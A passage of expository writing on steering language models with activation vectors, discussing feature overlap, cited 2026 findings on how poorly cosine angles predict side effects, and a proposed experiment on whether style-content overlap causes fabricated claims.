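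The features also barely interacted, so steering one had nearly the same effect whether or not the researchers were steering another. This doesn't guarantee clean control either, because each edit can still change both tone and subject matter.

*Parasite Features* (2026) notes that a direction can change a model's output without distinguishing its inputs. A probe may therefore find a direction that separates formal from informal text but doesn't make the model write formally. Two directions may also interact in ways that mechanisms in the model normally offset. Strong steering could overwhelm those mechanisms, and angles measured on ordinary text would then be a poor predictor of what happens at high λ.

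Overlap is still worth reducing. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) presents a theoretical argument and a small numerical example in which less overlap between features makes interventions more precise. In real models, however, the angle between two vectors predicts side effects poorly. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports that, across 1,176 measurements, cosine correlated weakly with the signed effect of steering one behaviour on another (0.29). The absolute values of the cosine and the effect had almost no correlation (0.04). Developers can use geometry to help choose which vectors to try, but they still need to check the facts in the output.

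An experiment could test whether overlap between style and factual content inside the model contributes to fabrication. Researchers would train probes for particular facts on texts that share a style, then remove the directions the probes find from a style vector. They would steer the same model with the original and projected vectors, adjust λ until both gave equal style strength, and compare the number of unsupported claims in each output with an unsteered control. If the projected vector produced fewer unsupported claims than the original, overlap at the steered layer was probably causing some of the fabrications. If it didn't, the cause could lie in later layers, in the words already written or in content that the probes missed.
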